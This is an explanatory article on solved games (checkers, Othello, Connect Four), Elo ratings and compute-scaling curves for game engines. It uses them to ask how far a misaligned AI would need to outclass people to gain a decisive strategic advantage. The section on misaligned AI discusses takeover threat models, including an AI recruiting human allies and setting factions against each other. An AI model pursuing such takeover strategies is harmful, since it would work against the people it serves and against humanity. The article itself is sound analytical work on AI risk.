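# What solved games and engine strength curves reveal about ceilings on superhuman strategic advantage

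## What do "solved", "Elo" and "decisive advantage" mean?

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe in the United States) ends in a draw whenever both players avoid mistakes. Any adult who pays attention can do this, so even a superintelligent machine would only draw against them. Nobody has solved chess, which would mean proving what happens when both sides play as well as possible, but an ordinary phone can outplay every human alive. Onmanorama (2025) reported that when the podcaster Joe Rogan asked Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player in the world since 2011, whether he could beat his phone at its highest level, Carlsen answered "No, no chance".

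So the stronger player has no edge in the game that people understand completely, but a very large one in the game that nobody understands completely. This matters outside games because some researchers fear that a future AI system could gain a comparable edge over humanity as a whole, and nobody knows how capable it would have to be. Games offer some evidence because they have exact rules, exact results and decades of records.

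### Game value and the grades of solution

Take a two-player game without chance or hidden information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Every position in it has a value: a win, a loss or a draw for the player to move, if both sides play as well as possible from there on. The calculation starts at the end. Give each finished position a score of 1 (win), 0 (draw) or −1 (loss), then step backwards one move at a time. The value of an unfinished position is the best that the player to move can get, and because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for that player, the sign flips at every step. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes the rule as

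V(p) = max over legal moves m of −V(p·m),

where p·m is the position that follows when a player makes move m in position p. The value of the starting position is the game value. For noughts and crosses it is 0, a draw.

Perfect play never worsens the result a player can force from the current position. In a lost position, every legal move therefore counts as perfect, because none can make the forced result worse, even if only one of them would give a human opponent any trouble.

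Allis (1994) set out three grades of solution in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, and they are still used, for example in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026). Takizawa has added a fourth grade between weak and strong.

| Grade | What someone has to know | What it gives a player of noughts and crosses |
|---|---|---|
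| Ultra-weak | The game value | The knowledge that the game is a draw, but no method for drawing it |
| Weak | The game value and a method for achieving it from the start | At least a draw in every game, though the method may pass up wins |
| Semi-strong | The value of every position that can arise while one side plays perfectly, and that side's best move | At least a draw, and a win after any losing mistake by the opponent |
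| Strong | The result of perfect play, and how to get it, in every legal position | All of that, and the right move even in a game taken over from two bad players |

Hex has an ultra-weak solution, a proof that the first player can win which doesn't show how. In Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, draws are impossible, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning method, the first player could make any opening move and then use that method with an extra stone on the board. The players can't both win, so the second player has no such method, and since there are no draws, the first player must have one.

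Weak and strong solutions differ in how they handle an opponent's blunders. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe opens in the top-left corner and the second makes the losing reply of top middle. The first player takes the centre, which forces a block in the bottom-right corner, and then takes the bottom-left corner, which threatens two lines at once. A weak solution need not contain this win. As Allis points out, it only has to secure a draw, whereas a strong solution has to show how to exploit every mistake. Semi-strong solutions also show how to exploit an opponent's mistakes, but they take far less computation because they leave out positions that arise only when both sides have erred. For Connect Four, Takizawa found that this cuts the number of positions by a factor of about 9,000.

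Allis counted a game as weakly or strongly solved only if the method runs on reasonable resources, by which he meant something like a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without that condition, chess would already count as solved, because searching every line to the end would give perfect play, even though no machine could ever finish the search. "Solved" therefore depends partly on what computation is feasible. In ordinary use it means at least weakly solved, the grade that the proofs for checkers and Othello aim at.

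### How engines play without a solution

Researchers who wanted strong programs for hard games gave up perfect decisions early. Epstein (2022), in *Playing for More than the Win*, calls this the field's first compromise, made because such games have too many positions for a program to examine them all. An engine, meaning a program that plays a game, instead looks some way ahead, through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. Where the search stops, an evaluation function gives each position an estimated score. The engine carries those scores back to the present position by the same sign-flipping rule that defines the true value, and plays the move that does best against the best reply.

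A chess engine can't search very deeply if it examines every move. There are 20 possible moves at the start of a game and usually more later, and according to the developers of Stockfish, a leading engine, a full search would get stuck at a depth of perhaps eight to ten half-moves. So the engine discards most branches. At a depth of 50 half-moves, Stockfish 15.1 considered on average only about one and a half moves at each step. As a result, although it plays far better than any human, it sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that a slower, complete search would have found.

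People once wrote evaluation functions by hand, but a program can also learn one by self-play. It plays both sides of many games and adjusts its evaluation based on the results, which makes it a better opponent for itself in the next round. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did this in 1959 with a few dozen features that he had chosen. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top-ranked Go professional in 2016, began with 30 million examples from expert play and then improved by playing itself. This training produces evaluations that tend to lead to wins, but it doesn't prove anything about the game.

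### What an Elo rating measures

Since nobody can measure how far an engine is from perfect play in an unsolved game, the usual yardstick is results against other players. The physicist Arpad Elo (1903–92) devised the rating system that bears his name, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by D points, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

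with a win counting 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For a gap of 0 the power of ten is 1, so E = 1/2 = 0.50. A gap of 400 gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. The formula predicts points and not wins, so a high share of draws can hold the gap between two players down.

Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that after each game, a player's rating changes by a constant K times the difference between their actual and expected scores. Established top players have a K of 10, so they gain 5 points for beating an equal and a tenth of a point for beating someone 800 points weaker.

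Berg also checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between strong human players and nearly 100,000 between engines. It fit fairly well once he allowed for an advantage of 35 to 39 points for moving first. But humans did somewhat better against much higher-rated opponents than the formula predicts, while engines did worse. Applying a rating gap from one population to the other is therefore likely to introduce some distortion.

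An Elo rating has meaning only within a pool of players who play one another. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player on a list would change no prediction. Stockfish 15.1 has been rated above 4,000 on some engine lists, and Carlsen's highest rating on the human list is 2,882. These lists have different anchors, so the expected score of more than 0.998 that the formula gives the engine is not valid. Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to establish the engine's rating on the human scale, because a human would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins. If one side wins every game, no finite rating gap fits the result.

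The scale has no built-in top either. A game may have a ceiling, a maximum strength that no player can exceed, but the Elo formula doesn't include it. If a group of careful adults with equal ratings played only noughts and crosses, every game would be a draw and their ratings would stay the same. A superintelligent newcomer would also draw every game and end up with that rating. The ratings would show that the players are equally strong, but they would look the same if the players were all equally bad at a much deeper game and happened to draw.

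### Perfect play, dominance and exploiting mistakes

Discussions of game-playing AI often confuse three achievements: playing perfectly, beating every current opponent, and gaining as much as possible from an opponent's mistakes. Playing perfectly doesn't guarantee wins, since a perfect player of noughts and crosses only draws against a careful adult. Beating everyone doesn't require perfection either, since Stockfish beats all humans but still occasionally misses a short checkmate. The difference between playing perfectly and exploiting mistakes is harder to see. The clearest evidence for it comes from Nine Men's Morris, a board game in which players place and slide pieces to form rows of three and capture the other side's pieces.

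Nine Men's Morris is a draw with perfect play, and a program with a strong solution never loses from the start. But it often draws even with novices, because it chooses arbitrarily among the moves that preserve the draw. One of these moves may leave the opponent one mistake from losing, while another may leave the program itself in the harder position. To fix this, Gévay and Danner (2014), in *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris*, sorted the drawn positions by where best play would lead and ranked those endings by how promising they were. A draw that ends with six pieces against three, for example, ranks well for the side with six. Their program still makes only perfect moves, but among these it chooses those that lead to the draws an imperfect opponent will find hardest to hold.

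They then tested both versions against an ordinary search program with no access to the solution, in matches of at least 200 games. Against the program's weakest setting, the plain perfect player won 17% of games and the improved one won 57%. When the program searched about eight times as many positions per move, they won 12% and 25%. On a public games site, the plain version won 11 of 47 games against players with the title of master, and the improved version won 18 of 36. The samples of games against humans are small, but the improved version won more often in those too.

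Neither version can lose from the starting position, so every game they did not win was a draw, and the Elo formula applies directly. Against the weakest setting, the plain version scored 0.585 per game, a lead of about 60 points, and the improved version scored 0.785, a lead of about 225. Two players who never make an error can therefore differ by about 165 Elo points. A player's rating depends on the weaknesses of the opponents in the pool as much as on the player's own soundness. The advantage also shrinks as the opponents improve, and it would vanish against a perfect opponent.

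### Misaligned AI and decisive strategic advantage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an AI system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. This definition includes quite minor misbehaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the sense that concerns takeover, in which a system optimises for undesirable effects in the real world and, because it is smarter than people, is in an adversarial relationship with them. Comparing a misaligned system to a game opponent is apt only in this second sense.

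The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the fear of an AI takeover its standard form. It defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would let an AI achieve "complete world domination". An AI that wrecked human civilisation and destroyed itself in the same attack would not meet this standard. The plainer term "decisive advantage" means something weaker, an edge large enough that the stronger side reliably gets its way against the opposition it actually faces, as the chess engine Stockfish does against Magnus Carlsen.

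Both notions, like Elo, are relative to the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. In Katja Grace's online reading group *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Joshua Fox cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew a large empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that these conquests owed much to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also find human allies, and might set one faction against another. Paul Christiano noted that the project under discussion, with a budget of a billion dollars, would still be smaller than the world's militaries even after a thousandfold rise in productivity. An AI project might therefore start with far fewer resources than its rivals, whereas a chess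 engine starts with the same pieces as its opponent.

How much ability would make up for that is unknown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the level of intelligence required for a decisive strategic advantage among its open research questions. Noughts and crosses shows only that solving a domain is not sufficient for an advantage, because opponents may already play at the ceiling. There are two competing answers to whether a solution, or something close to one, is necessary.

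One view is that a decisive advantage requires perfect play, because anything less leaves weaknesses that an opponent with everything at stake will look for. On this view, an AI's edge over people would stay limited, because the real world is vastly more complicated than chess and no machine will ever solve it. If this is right, engines should have come to dominate humans only as they approached perfect play, and determined people should still be finding ways to beat them.

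The rival answer is that superiority depends on the gap between the two players, however far both are from perfect play. A misaligned AI would then only need to make fewer and less serious mistakes than the people opposing it, in some domain where the ceiling is well above human ability. If this is right, programs should have dominated human players at a game long before anyone solved it, and a strong enough player should be able to give up material or time at the start and still win.

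## Did programs have to solve a game before they dominated it?

Programs overtook the best human players at checkers, Othello, chess and Go without solving any of them. Checkers was solved about 11 years later and Othello about 26 years later, and chess and Go remain unsolved. Some simpler games, such as Connect Four, were solved so early that programs can't have dominated them for long beforehand.

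### When programs overtook the best players

The first press reports that a computer had mastered checkers, in 1962, were wrong. Arthur Samuel's program had won one game against Robert Nealy, who advertised himself as a master. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, point out that Nealy had never reached that level, that he lost through a trivial mistake, and that he won a match against the program a year later without losing a game. In 1965 the program lost all eight of its games against the two players then contesting the world championship.

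No serious challenger appeared until 1989, when Jonathan Schaeffer and others at the University of Alberta began work on a program called Chinook. Its main opponent was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who lost just seven games in the last 45 years of his life, according to Schaeffer's *Marion Tinsley* (1996). Tinsley won a 14-game match in 1990 by one win to none, and the two met for a world title in London in August 1992. After 14 games, Tinsley was behind by two wins to one. He blamed jet lag and lack of sleep, according to Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992). Then Chinook froze in the 18th game and its operators had to resign. Tinsley won the match by four wins to two, with 33 draws. In the 1994 rematch, he withdrew because of ill health after six draws, and doctors found a week later that he had cancer. Because he gave up the title when he withdrew, Chinook became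 champion without ever having won a match against him.

Chinook's other games are better evidence of its strength. In January 1995 it defended the title against Don Lafferty, another of the world's top players, with one win, no losses and 31 draws, according to the University of Alberta's *Man vs. Machine World Championship*. Schaeffer and Lake counted a single loss in its last 242 games against the strongest opposition. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) judged it much stronger than all humans by 1996. But its 16.5 points from 32 games against Lafferty correspond to a lead of only about 11 Elo points, because a top human could still hold it to a draw in nearly every game.

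The result in Othello was far more lopsided. Players take turns placing discs, and each new disc flips any enemy discs in a line between it and another disc of its own colour. The player with more discs at the end wins. In August 1997 Logistello, a program by Michael Buro, beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to none. Murakami (2000), in *Othello*, recalls that his best result was a 27–37 loss and that he finished one game with only nine discs. A single move can flip up to 18 discs in up to eight directions, which makes future positions very hard to picture. Murakami could follow several lines 10 to 15 moves ahead, while Logistello searched every line to 14 moves and promising ones to 22. With 24 squares left, it could work out the exact result within six minutes.

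Othello programs may well have overtaken people before that match. In 1993 the computer scientist Hans Berliner wrote that human players were refusing all computer challenges because they feared defeat. Murakami took this as an insult and offered to play anyone, but nobody arranged a match until 1997. The gap between dominance and solution was therefore at least 26 years.

It is less clear when programs came to dominate chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. Although it examined 200 million positions a second to Kasparov's two (Schaeffer, 2001, *A Gamut of Games*), it won by only one point. Three years later, Murakami thought that Kasparov was probably still the better player. By 2007, however, Schaeffer and his colleagues on the checkers project listed chess among the games with superhuman programs. Even if dominance began only then,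 it has lasted almost 20 years, and chess is still unsolved.

In Go, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, almost all of whom said no human would have played it. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes about his reply and lost the game.

| Game | Program overtakes the best humans | Solution | Gap |
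|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1994–96 (Chinook) | 2007 (weak) | 11–13 years |
| Othello | 1997 (Logistello) | 2023 (weak) | 26 years |
| Chess | 1997 (Deep Blue) | None | 29 years so far |
| Go | 2016 (AlphaGo) | None | 10 years so far |
| Connect Four | No clear date | 1988 | Close to zero |
| Nine men's morris | No clear date | By 1994 | Close to zero |

The games that researchers solved in 2025 and 2026 add no new row to this table, because they are small or abstract and have no history of contests between programs and human champions. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) covers all 15,765,750 deals of a small two-player game, which took 92 minutes on 20 processor cores. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) covers a reduced version of a one-player puzzle. In *The transversal achievement game on a square grid* (2026), two players claim cells until one of them has a set with exactly one cell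 in each row and column, and the first player wins on every board 4×4 or larger.

Researchers have also made progress on solving Go, but only on tiny boards. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved 5×5 Go in 16 minutes, where the previous best program needed more than five hours, and found the values of eleven boards that nobody had solved under any rules. Their largest boards have 30 points, compared with 361 on a full-size board. The solutions also depend heavily on the exact rules. On the 4×7 board, Black wins all 28 points under a simplified rule about repeated positions, but only 12 under the stricter rule that computer Go normally uses. In *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, Dornbusch (2026) reported Musk's prediction that people will one day solve chess completely.

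### How the checkers proof worked

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, far too many to examine one by one, so Schaeffer and his colleagues searched forward from the start of the game and backward from the end until the two searches met.

For the end of the game, they built tables that give the result of perfect play for every position with few enough pieces (chess has similar tables). They began with the 120 positions that contain a single piece, all of them wins for its owner. They then solved the 6,972 positions with two pieces. From each of these, play leads either to a capture, which gives a one-piece position with a known result, or to a repetition, which is a draw. They used the two-piece results to solve the three-piece positions in the same way, and so on up to ten pieces.

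Building the eight-piece tables took from 1989 to 1996. The team then stopped until 2001 because the rest of the problem was still too hard. When it resumed, it rebuilt the same tables in a month on newer computers, and it finished the ten-piece tables in 2005. The ten-piece tables hold 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. That is only about one in 13 million of all checkers positions, but players must capture whenever they can, so games reach these positions quickly.

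The other half of the work ran forward from the opening. A managing program kept a tree of moves and replies and chose which positions to examine next. It started with the line of play that human experts considered best, to reach relevant positions early. Chinook searched each chosen position for about 15 seconds. If Chinook couldn't prove a result, a program designed for building proofs tried for another 100 seconds.

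If that failed too, the managing program used Chinook's estimate of the position to decide where to look next. It also used these estimates to outline the whole proof before completing it. At first it treated any position with a large enough Chinook score as won or lost, then raised the threshold each round until only proved results counted. Chinook's estimates therefore affected how long the proof took, but errors in them could not make the final result wrong.

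This kind of proof can skip most of the game. To show that Black can at least draw, it needs only one good move for each of Black's turns, although it must cover every White reply. If each player had eight moves to choose from and a game contained 47 moves without a capture, assumptions the team called unreasonably optimistic, a full search would cover 8^47, or about 10^42, positions. Because the proof needs only one move at half of the turns, it would cover roughly the square root of that number, about 10^21. Searching that many positions would still have taken more than a lifetime, but the endgame tables and a well-chosen search order reduced the actual number to about 10^14.

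Black moves first and has seven opening moves. For one of them, the team proved that none of White's seven replies wins and that one of those replies holds Black to a draw, so Black can guarantee at least a draw. For each of the other six opening moves, the team found a White reply that prevents Black from winning. The game is therefore a draw with perfect play. The proof needed results for only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

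### How the Othello proof worked

In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) built the proof around Edax, an existing engine already among the strongest at normal playing speeds. Othello begins with 60 empty squares. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 distinct positions that have 50 empty squares and at least one legal move, and ran Edax on each for ten seconds, or longer if the estimate was close to a draw. A selection program then picked 2,587 of these positions such that, if Edax's predictions for all of them were correct, the game had to be a draw.

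The next step was to prove the predictions. For each of the 2,587 positions, Takizawa's software chose later positions, with 36 empty squares, whose results would be enough to prove the prediction. A modified version of Edax searched these to the end of the game. Whenever a result differed from the estimate, the software chose more positions to complete the proof. Edax solved about 1.5 billion of these later positions, and all 2,587 predictions were correct.

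| | Checkers | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| All positions (estimate for Othello) | 5 × 10^20 | 10^28 |
| Positions in endgame tables | 3.9 × 10^13 | None |
| Positions in the forward search | About 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Forward search as a share of all positions | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 7 billion |
| Game value | Draw | Draw |

At the search speed that Takizawa reports, a single 3 GHz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years. Much of this computation went into positions where Edax's estimate already clearly favoured one side. Someone who only wants to win can head for such a position and play on, but a proof has to show that the advantage holds against every defence, including moves that no sensible opponent would try. Some lopsided positions were especially slow to solve, possibly because Edax misjudges positions that rarely occur in real games.

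Programs dominated these games before the games were solved partly because beating a champion only takes better choices than the champion makes in the positions that actually arise, whereas a proof has to cover every possible opponent. Another reason is that a strong engine helps build the proof by indicating which moves to try first, as Chinook did for checkers and Edax for Othello.

### What the proofs revealed about earlier play

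Experts had predicted a draw in both games long before the proofs confirmed it. We can learn much less from the proofs about how often champions and older programs made mistakes. A weak solution gives results only for the positions the proof needed, so nobody can use it to check every move of an old game, and neither paper counts past players' errors. The limited evidence on those errors comes mostly from other sources.

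In checkers, the evidence suggests that the best human play was already very good. Schaeffer and his colleagues compared the main lines of their proof with published human analysis and found only unimportant errors in the analysis. Earlier checks of the wider opening literature with Chinook had led to hundreds of corrections and refuted a few major lines. Tinsley could outdo the program's calculations. In the tenth game of their 1990 match, he said "You're going to regret that" after Chinook's tenth move. Chinook was searching about 20 moves deep and its evaluation favoured its own side, but according to Schaeffer it would have had to look 60 moves ahead to find that the move lost. A later version of the program proved that Tinsley was right and that another move would have drawn.

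Chinook still had known faults when it took the title. After the 1992 match its developers found wrong entries in its endgame tables, and during its run of 242 games with one loss it also drew from a position it should have lost. But with that record, it can't have made many mistakes that changed a game's result. Someone who believes that dominance requires nearly perfect play could cite checkers, because the best human almost never made a losing mistake, and Chinook overtook the human field only when it almost never made one either.

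Othello fits that view less well, because its human champions were much further from perfect play. The starting position is a draw, so a player who loses must have made at least one mistake that changed the result. Murakami lost all six of his games, so he must have made at least six such mistakes. (The same reasoning doesn't work for tournament checkers, where organisers pick the first three moves at random.) Murakami wrote that people often struggle to find the best move with just five empty squares left, and that with 15 it is nearly impossible. Logistello played perfectly once about 24 empty squares remained. How often it made mistakes before that is unknown, but it could make far more of them and still win than Chinook could against Tinsley.

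Both programs could play part of their game perfectly, Chinook by using its tables and Logistello by searching exhaustively near the end. This may have helped them dominate, but AlphaGo did so without a comparable partial solution. It had no such table, and the full-size Go board is much too large to search exhaustively until the game is almost over.

### Games where the solution came early

James Allen solved Connect Four in 1988, and Victor Allis published an independent solution 15 days later. Players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre column, though a good defender can delay the win until the 41st of the 42 discs. Both men relied on knowledge of the game's strategy, so they didn't have to list every position.

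A well-equipped home computer can now produce a complete list. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes an 89.6-gigabyte table with the result of every position, which took 47 hours to produce using one processor core and 128 gigabytes of memory. The method handles positions in large sets, each stored as a compact diagram of yes-or-no questions about the board. It first works forwards to find every position that can arise after each move, then backwards from the full boards to label each one a win, a draw or a loss. An earlier team had estimated that its own method would take 93 days on a machine with more memory.

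The new table added little playing strength, because John Tromp's 1995 database already let a program work out any position within seconds. Without the new table, Böck's search program needs only about two minutes to confirm the first player's win from an empty board.

Ralph Gasser solved nine men's morris by 1994, but the solution wasn't enough for dominance. In Gévay and Danner's experiments, the plain perfect player drew most of its games against masters.

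The clearest difference between these games and the others is size. Schaeffer and his colleagues give about 10^11 positions for nine men's morris and 10^14 for Connect Four, compared with 5 × 10^20 for checkers and somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50 for chess. A machine that could store or search a few trillion positions could solve the smaller games. In the larger ones, programs had decades to become very strong before a proof was feasible.

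Some huge games can be solved because their structure is simple. Schaeffer and Lake describe a variant of Go in which players take turns putting stones on empty squares and the first to place 181 stones wins. The 361-square board allows more than 10^170 arrangements, but the first player obviously always wins. Go-Moku, in which five stones in a row wins, is a more serious example. It has about 10^105 positions, yet Allis and two colleagues could solve it in 1993 because the first player can win with a series of threats that leave the opponent almost no choice. Researchers therefore distinguish a game's space complexity, the number of positions, from its decision complexity, the difficulty of finding correct moves. Every game solved before checkers was low in at least one of the two.

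Human skill also affects the time between dominating a game and solving it, because it determines how good a program has to be to dominate. Tinsley's near-perfect play delayed dominance in checkers, while the human limits that Murakami described brought it forward in Othello. If people had been much worse at checkers, a program could have dominated it years earlier, but solving it would have taken just as long.

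### Is the sample biased?

Checkers and Othello are the only games in the table with both a clear date of dominance and a later solution. Researchers chose them partly because they looked solvable. Both were large enough for programs to beat the champions before anyone had a proof, but small enough for a proof to follow within a few decades. A game that takes a hundred years to go from dominance to solution could not be in this group yet. The average gap among solved games is therefore probably too short as an estimate for games in general, and chess has already gone unsolved for longer after dominance than either game did. Correcting for this bias would strengthen the case that dominance comes first.

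The number of years is a poor measure because it depends on how hard people tried. The checkers team stopped for five years and resumed when computers had improved. Takizawa did much of the Othello work in the fifth of his working time that his employer lets staff spend on their own ideas. Forecasts of when a game would be solved have also been unreliable. A 1965 article in a leading scientific journal predicted that checkers would be "completely decidable" within ten years, but solving the game took 42.

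A more serious problem is that the cases are not independent. Chinook, Logistello and Deep Blue all reached the top between 1994 and 1997 by running similar deep searches on that decade's fast new computers, so they may be closer to one observation than three. AlphaGo adds a partly different method and a much larger game. But all four games have exact rules, no chance and no hidden information, which lets a program search ahead reliably. Computer scientists have essentially solved limit poker, which has both chance and hidden information, but only under a different definition of a solution.

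One clear counterexample refutes the claim that a player must solve a game before dominating it, so chess is enough, even if the sample may be biased. These weaknesses matter more for the claim that dominant programs were still far from perfect play. In checkers they probably weren't, and chess and Go have no solution to compare them with. One indirect test is to give an engine more computation and see whether it gets stronger, since an engine that already played perfectly could not improve.

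## How much playing strength does more computation buy?

Stockfish still beats copies of itself that have less time to search, so those copies can't be playing perfectly. These matches also show how much strength an engine gains from extra computation. An engine can use that computation in training, to learn how to evaluate positions, or during a game, to search ahead. Better software can reach the same strength with less computation of either kind.

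### Training

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learns a game entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses those estimates to find better moves, and training adjusts the network to match what the search found. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used this method to measure how strength at Hex depends on the amount of training.

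Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Each training run could use up to 10^12 arithmetic operations on the smallest board and up to 10^17 on the largest. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the networks at different stages of training and had them play one another, 1,024 games per pairing. Hex suited the experiment because the program MoHex plays it perfectly on boards of up to 9×9. Jones could therefore set perfect play at zero Elo and measure how far below it each network was, which nobody can do in chess.

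The best rating for a given amount of computation followed the same pattern on every board. With very little training, the networks played no better than at random. After that, their ratings rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in computation, without any sudden jumps, and levelled off at zero. The best networks split their games evenly with MoHex. (In Hex the first player can always win, so two perfect players who take turns going first each win half the games.)

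Larger boards left more room for improvement, with random play about 2,000 Elo below perfect play on the 9×9 board. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by only about seven, while the number of possible arrangements grew much faster. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's stone, so the number of arrangements rises about 129 million times. The networks can have seen only a tiny fraction of these. They still matched a perfect player, though the evidence for this is 128 games against MoHex rather than a proof.

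Jones also varied how much the networks searched during a game, from 1 to 512 positions per move. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search at the same strength, until the search was down to a single position. This ratio surprised Jones, who had expected search during play to take much less computation than training. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search has to deal only with the position on the board, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

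Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, tried the same method on Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players place stones on a 6×6 board, rotate one quarter of it after each move, and try to make a line of five. Neumann and Gros varied the width of the network's layers from 4 to 256 neurons, trained each size six times, and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. In both games, ratings again rose in a straight line against the logarithm of training computation, by about 220 Elo for every tenfold increase. Ratings also rose by about 350 Elo for every tenfold increase in network size, if training went on long enough. Neumann and Gros don't know why the line for Hex was so much steeper, but they suggest that the type of game or the design of the networks may be responsible.

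In Connect Four, playing strength levelled off near perfect play, with the largest networks coming within 10 Elo of a player that used a complete solver. In Pentago, which is also solved, the networks levelled off near the strength of an almost perfect opponent that took its early moves from a four-terabyte table of solved positions.

Yet the networks that came so close to perfect results still had large gaps in their knowledge. Neumann and Gros compared each network's immediate preferences, without any search, with a solver's best moves in Connect Four positions from random games. Even the largest networks were far from matching the solver. The test was strict, since it accepted only the fastest win in winning positions, and a search would have corrected some of the errors. But a player that starts from the normal position and plays well rarely reaches the positions that random play produces,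 so it loses little by misjudging them. A weak solution can leave out most of a game's positions for the same reason.

### Curves that flatten below the ceiling

An engine that stops improving has not necessarily reached perfect play. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that their largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones in checkers and in Oware, an African game in which players sow seeds around a board and capture them. A ceiling didn't cause the decline in Oware, because different training settings produced players with higher ratings.

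The probable cause is how often different positions appear in training. In all the games studied, a few positions are very common and most are rare. The pattern is close to Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common position appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. The networks learned positions roughly in order of frequency. In Connect Four and Pentago, the common positions are openings, which matter most and are hardest to judge. In checkers and Oware, pieces leave the board, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, and these become common too. The larger Oware networks became better at these easy endings but worse at openings, apparently because they lost some of what they had learned earlier in training.

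AlphaZero itself may be another example. Its ratings in chess and Go barely rose late in training. If the pattern from Connect Four and Pentago carries over to those games, this was partly because its network was up to 100 times too small for the amount of training it received. Neumann and Gros were cautious about this, since chess and Go are much larger games and AlphaZero used a different type of network. In an unsolved game, it is hard to tell whether a program has stopped improving because it is close to perfect play or because of its own limitations.

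### What a straight line of Elo means

Suppose that a player's rating is a constant plus c × log10(C), where C is the amount of computation. A player with computation C₁ then leads one with C₂ by D = c × log10(C₁/C₂). If E is the stronger player's expected score, the Elo formula gives the odds, meaning its expected points divided by its opponent's, as

E/(1 − E) = 10^(D/400).

Substituting for D gives

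E/(1 − E) = (C₁/C₂)^α, where α = c/400.

When Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, the odds follow a power law, and the slope determines the exponent α.

For example, one test in Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of results from the engine's developers, found that eight times as much thinking time was worth 218 Elo. Eight times is three doublings, so each doubling was worth about 73 Elo. That multiplies the odds by 10^(73/400), or about 1.5, which makes the exponent about 0.6. If the same rate continued, larger advantages in computation would have these effects:

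| Computation compared with the opponent's | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 73 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 8 times | 219 | 3.5 to 1 | 0.78 |
| 64 times | 438 | 12 to 1 | 0.93 |
| 1,024 times | 730 | 67 to 1 | 0.99 |

Engines get diminishing returns from computation when strength is measured in Elo, even if every doubling adds the same 73 points. Starting from one unit of computation, the first 73 points take one extra unit, and the tenth 73 points take 512. But each doubling still multiplies the odds by the same factor of 1.5. The odds grow more slowly than computation when the exponent relating them is below 1. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times the computation gives about four times the odds.

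*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports that steady improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration took exponential growth in computing power, and contrasts this with the power laws that economists usually assume. For chess and Go, much of the contrast comes from measuring strength in Elo, which is a logarithmic scale. The same progress measured by the odds of winning points would follow a power law.

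Ken Thompson, who helped build the 1980s chess machine Belle, may have made a related mistake. He described the gains from deeper search as flattening out, but a commenter on *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* suspected that Thompson had seen an ordinary logarithmic curve, on which a machine keeps improving as long as its computation keeps multiplying.

Jones described a simple model that gives a power law. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and whoever has the highest number wins. If one player draws twice as many numbers as the other, it holds the highest one two-thirds of the time, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the exponent is 1. The numbers could stand for strategies a player comes up with before using the best one. The fitted slope for Hex was somewhat steeper, with odds of about 2.4 to 1 for each doubling, and Jones thought the resemblance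 might be a coincidence. The slopes for Connect Four, Pentago and the Stockfish test were shallower than the model's.

### Thinking time

Stockfish gained 218 Elo when it had eight times as much time as an opposing copy, which had one minute for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. At the shorter time control, using eight processor threads instead of one gained only 179 Elo, because an engine loses some efficiency when it divides a search among processors.

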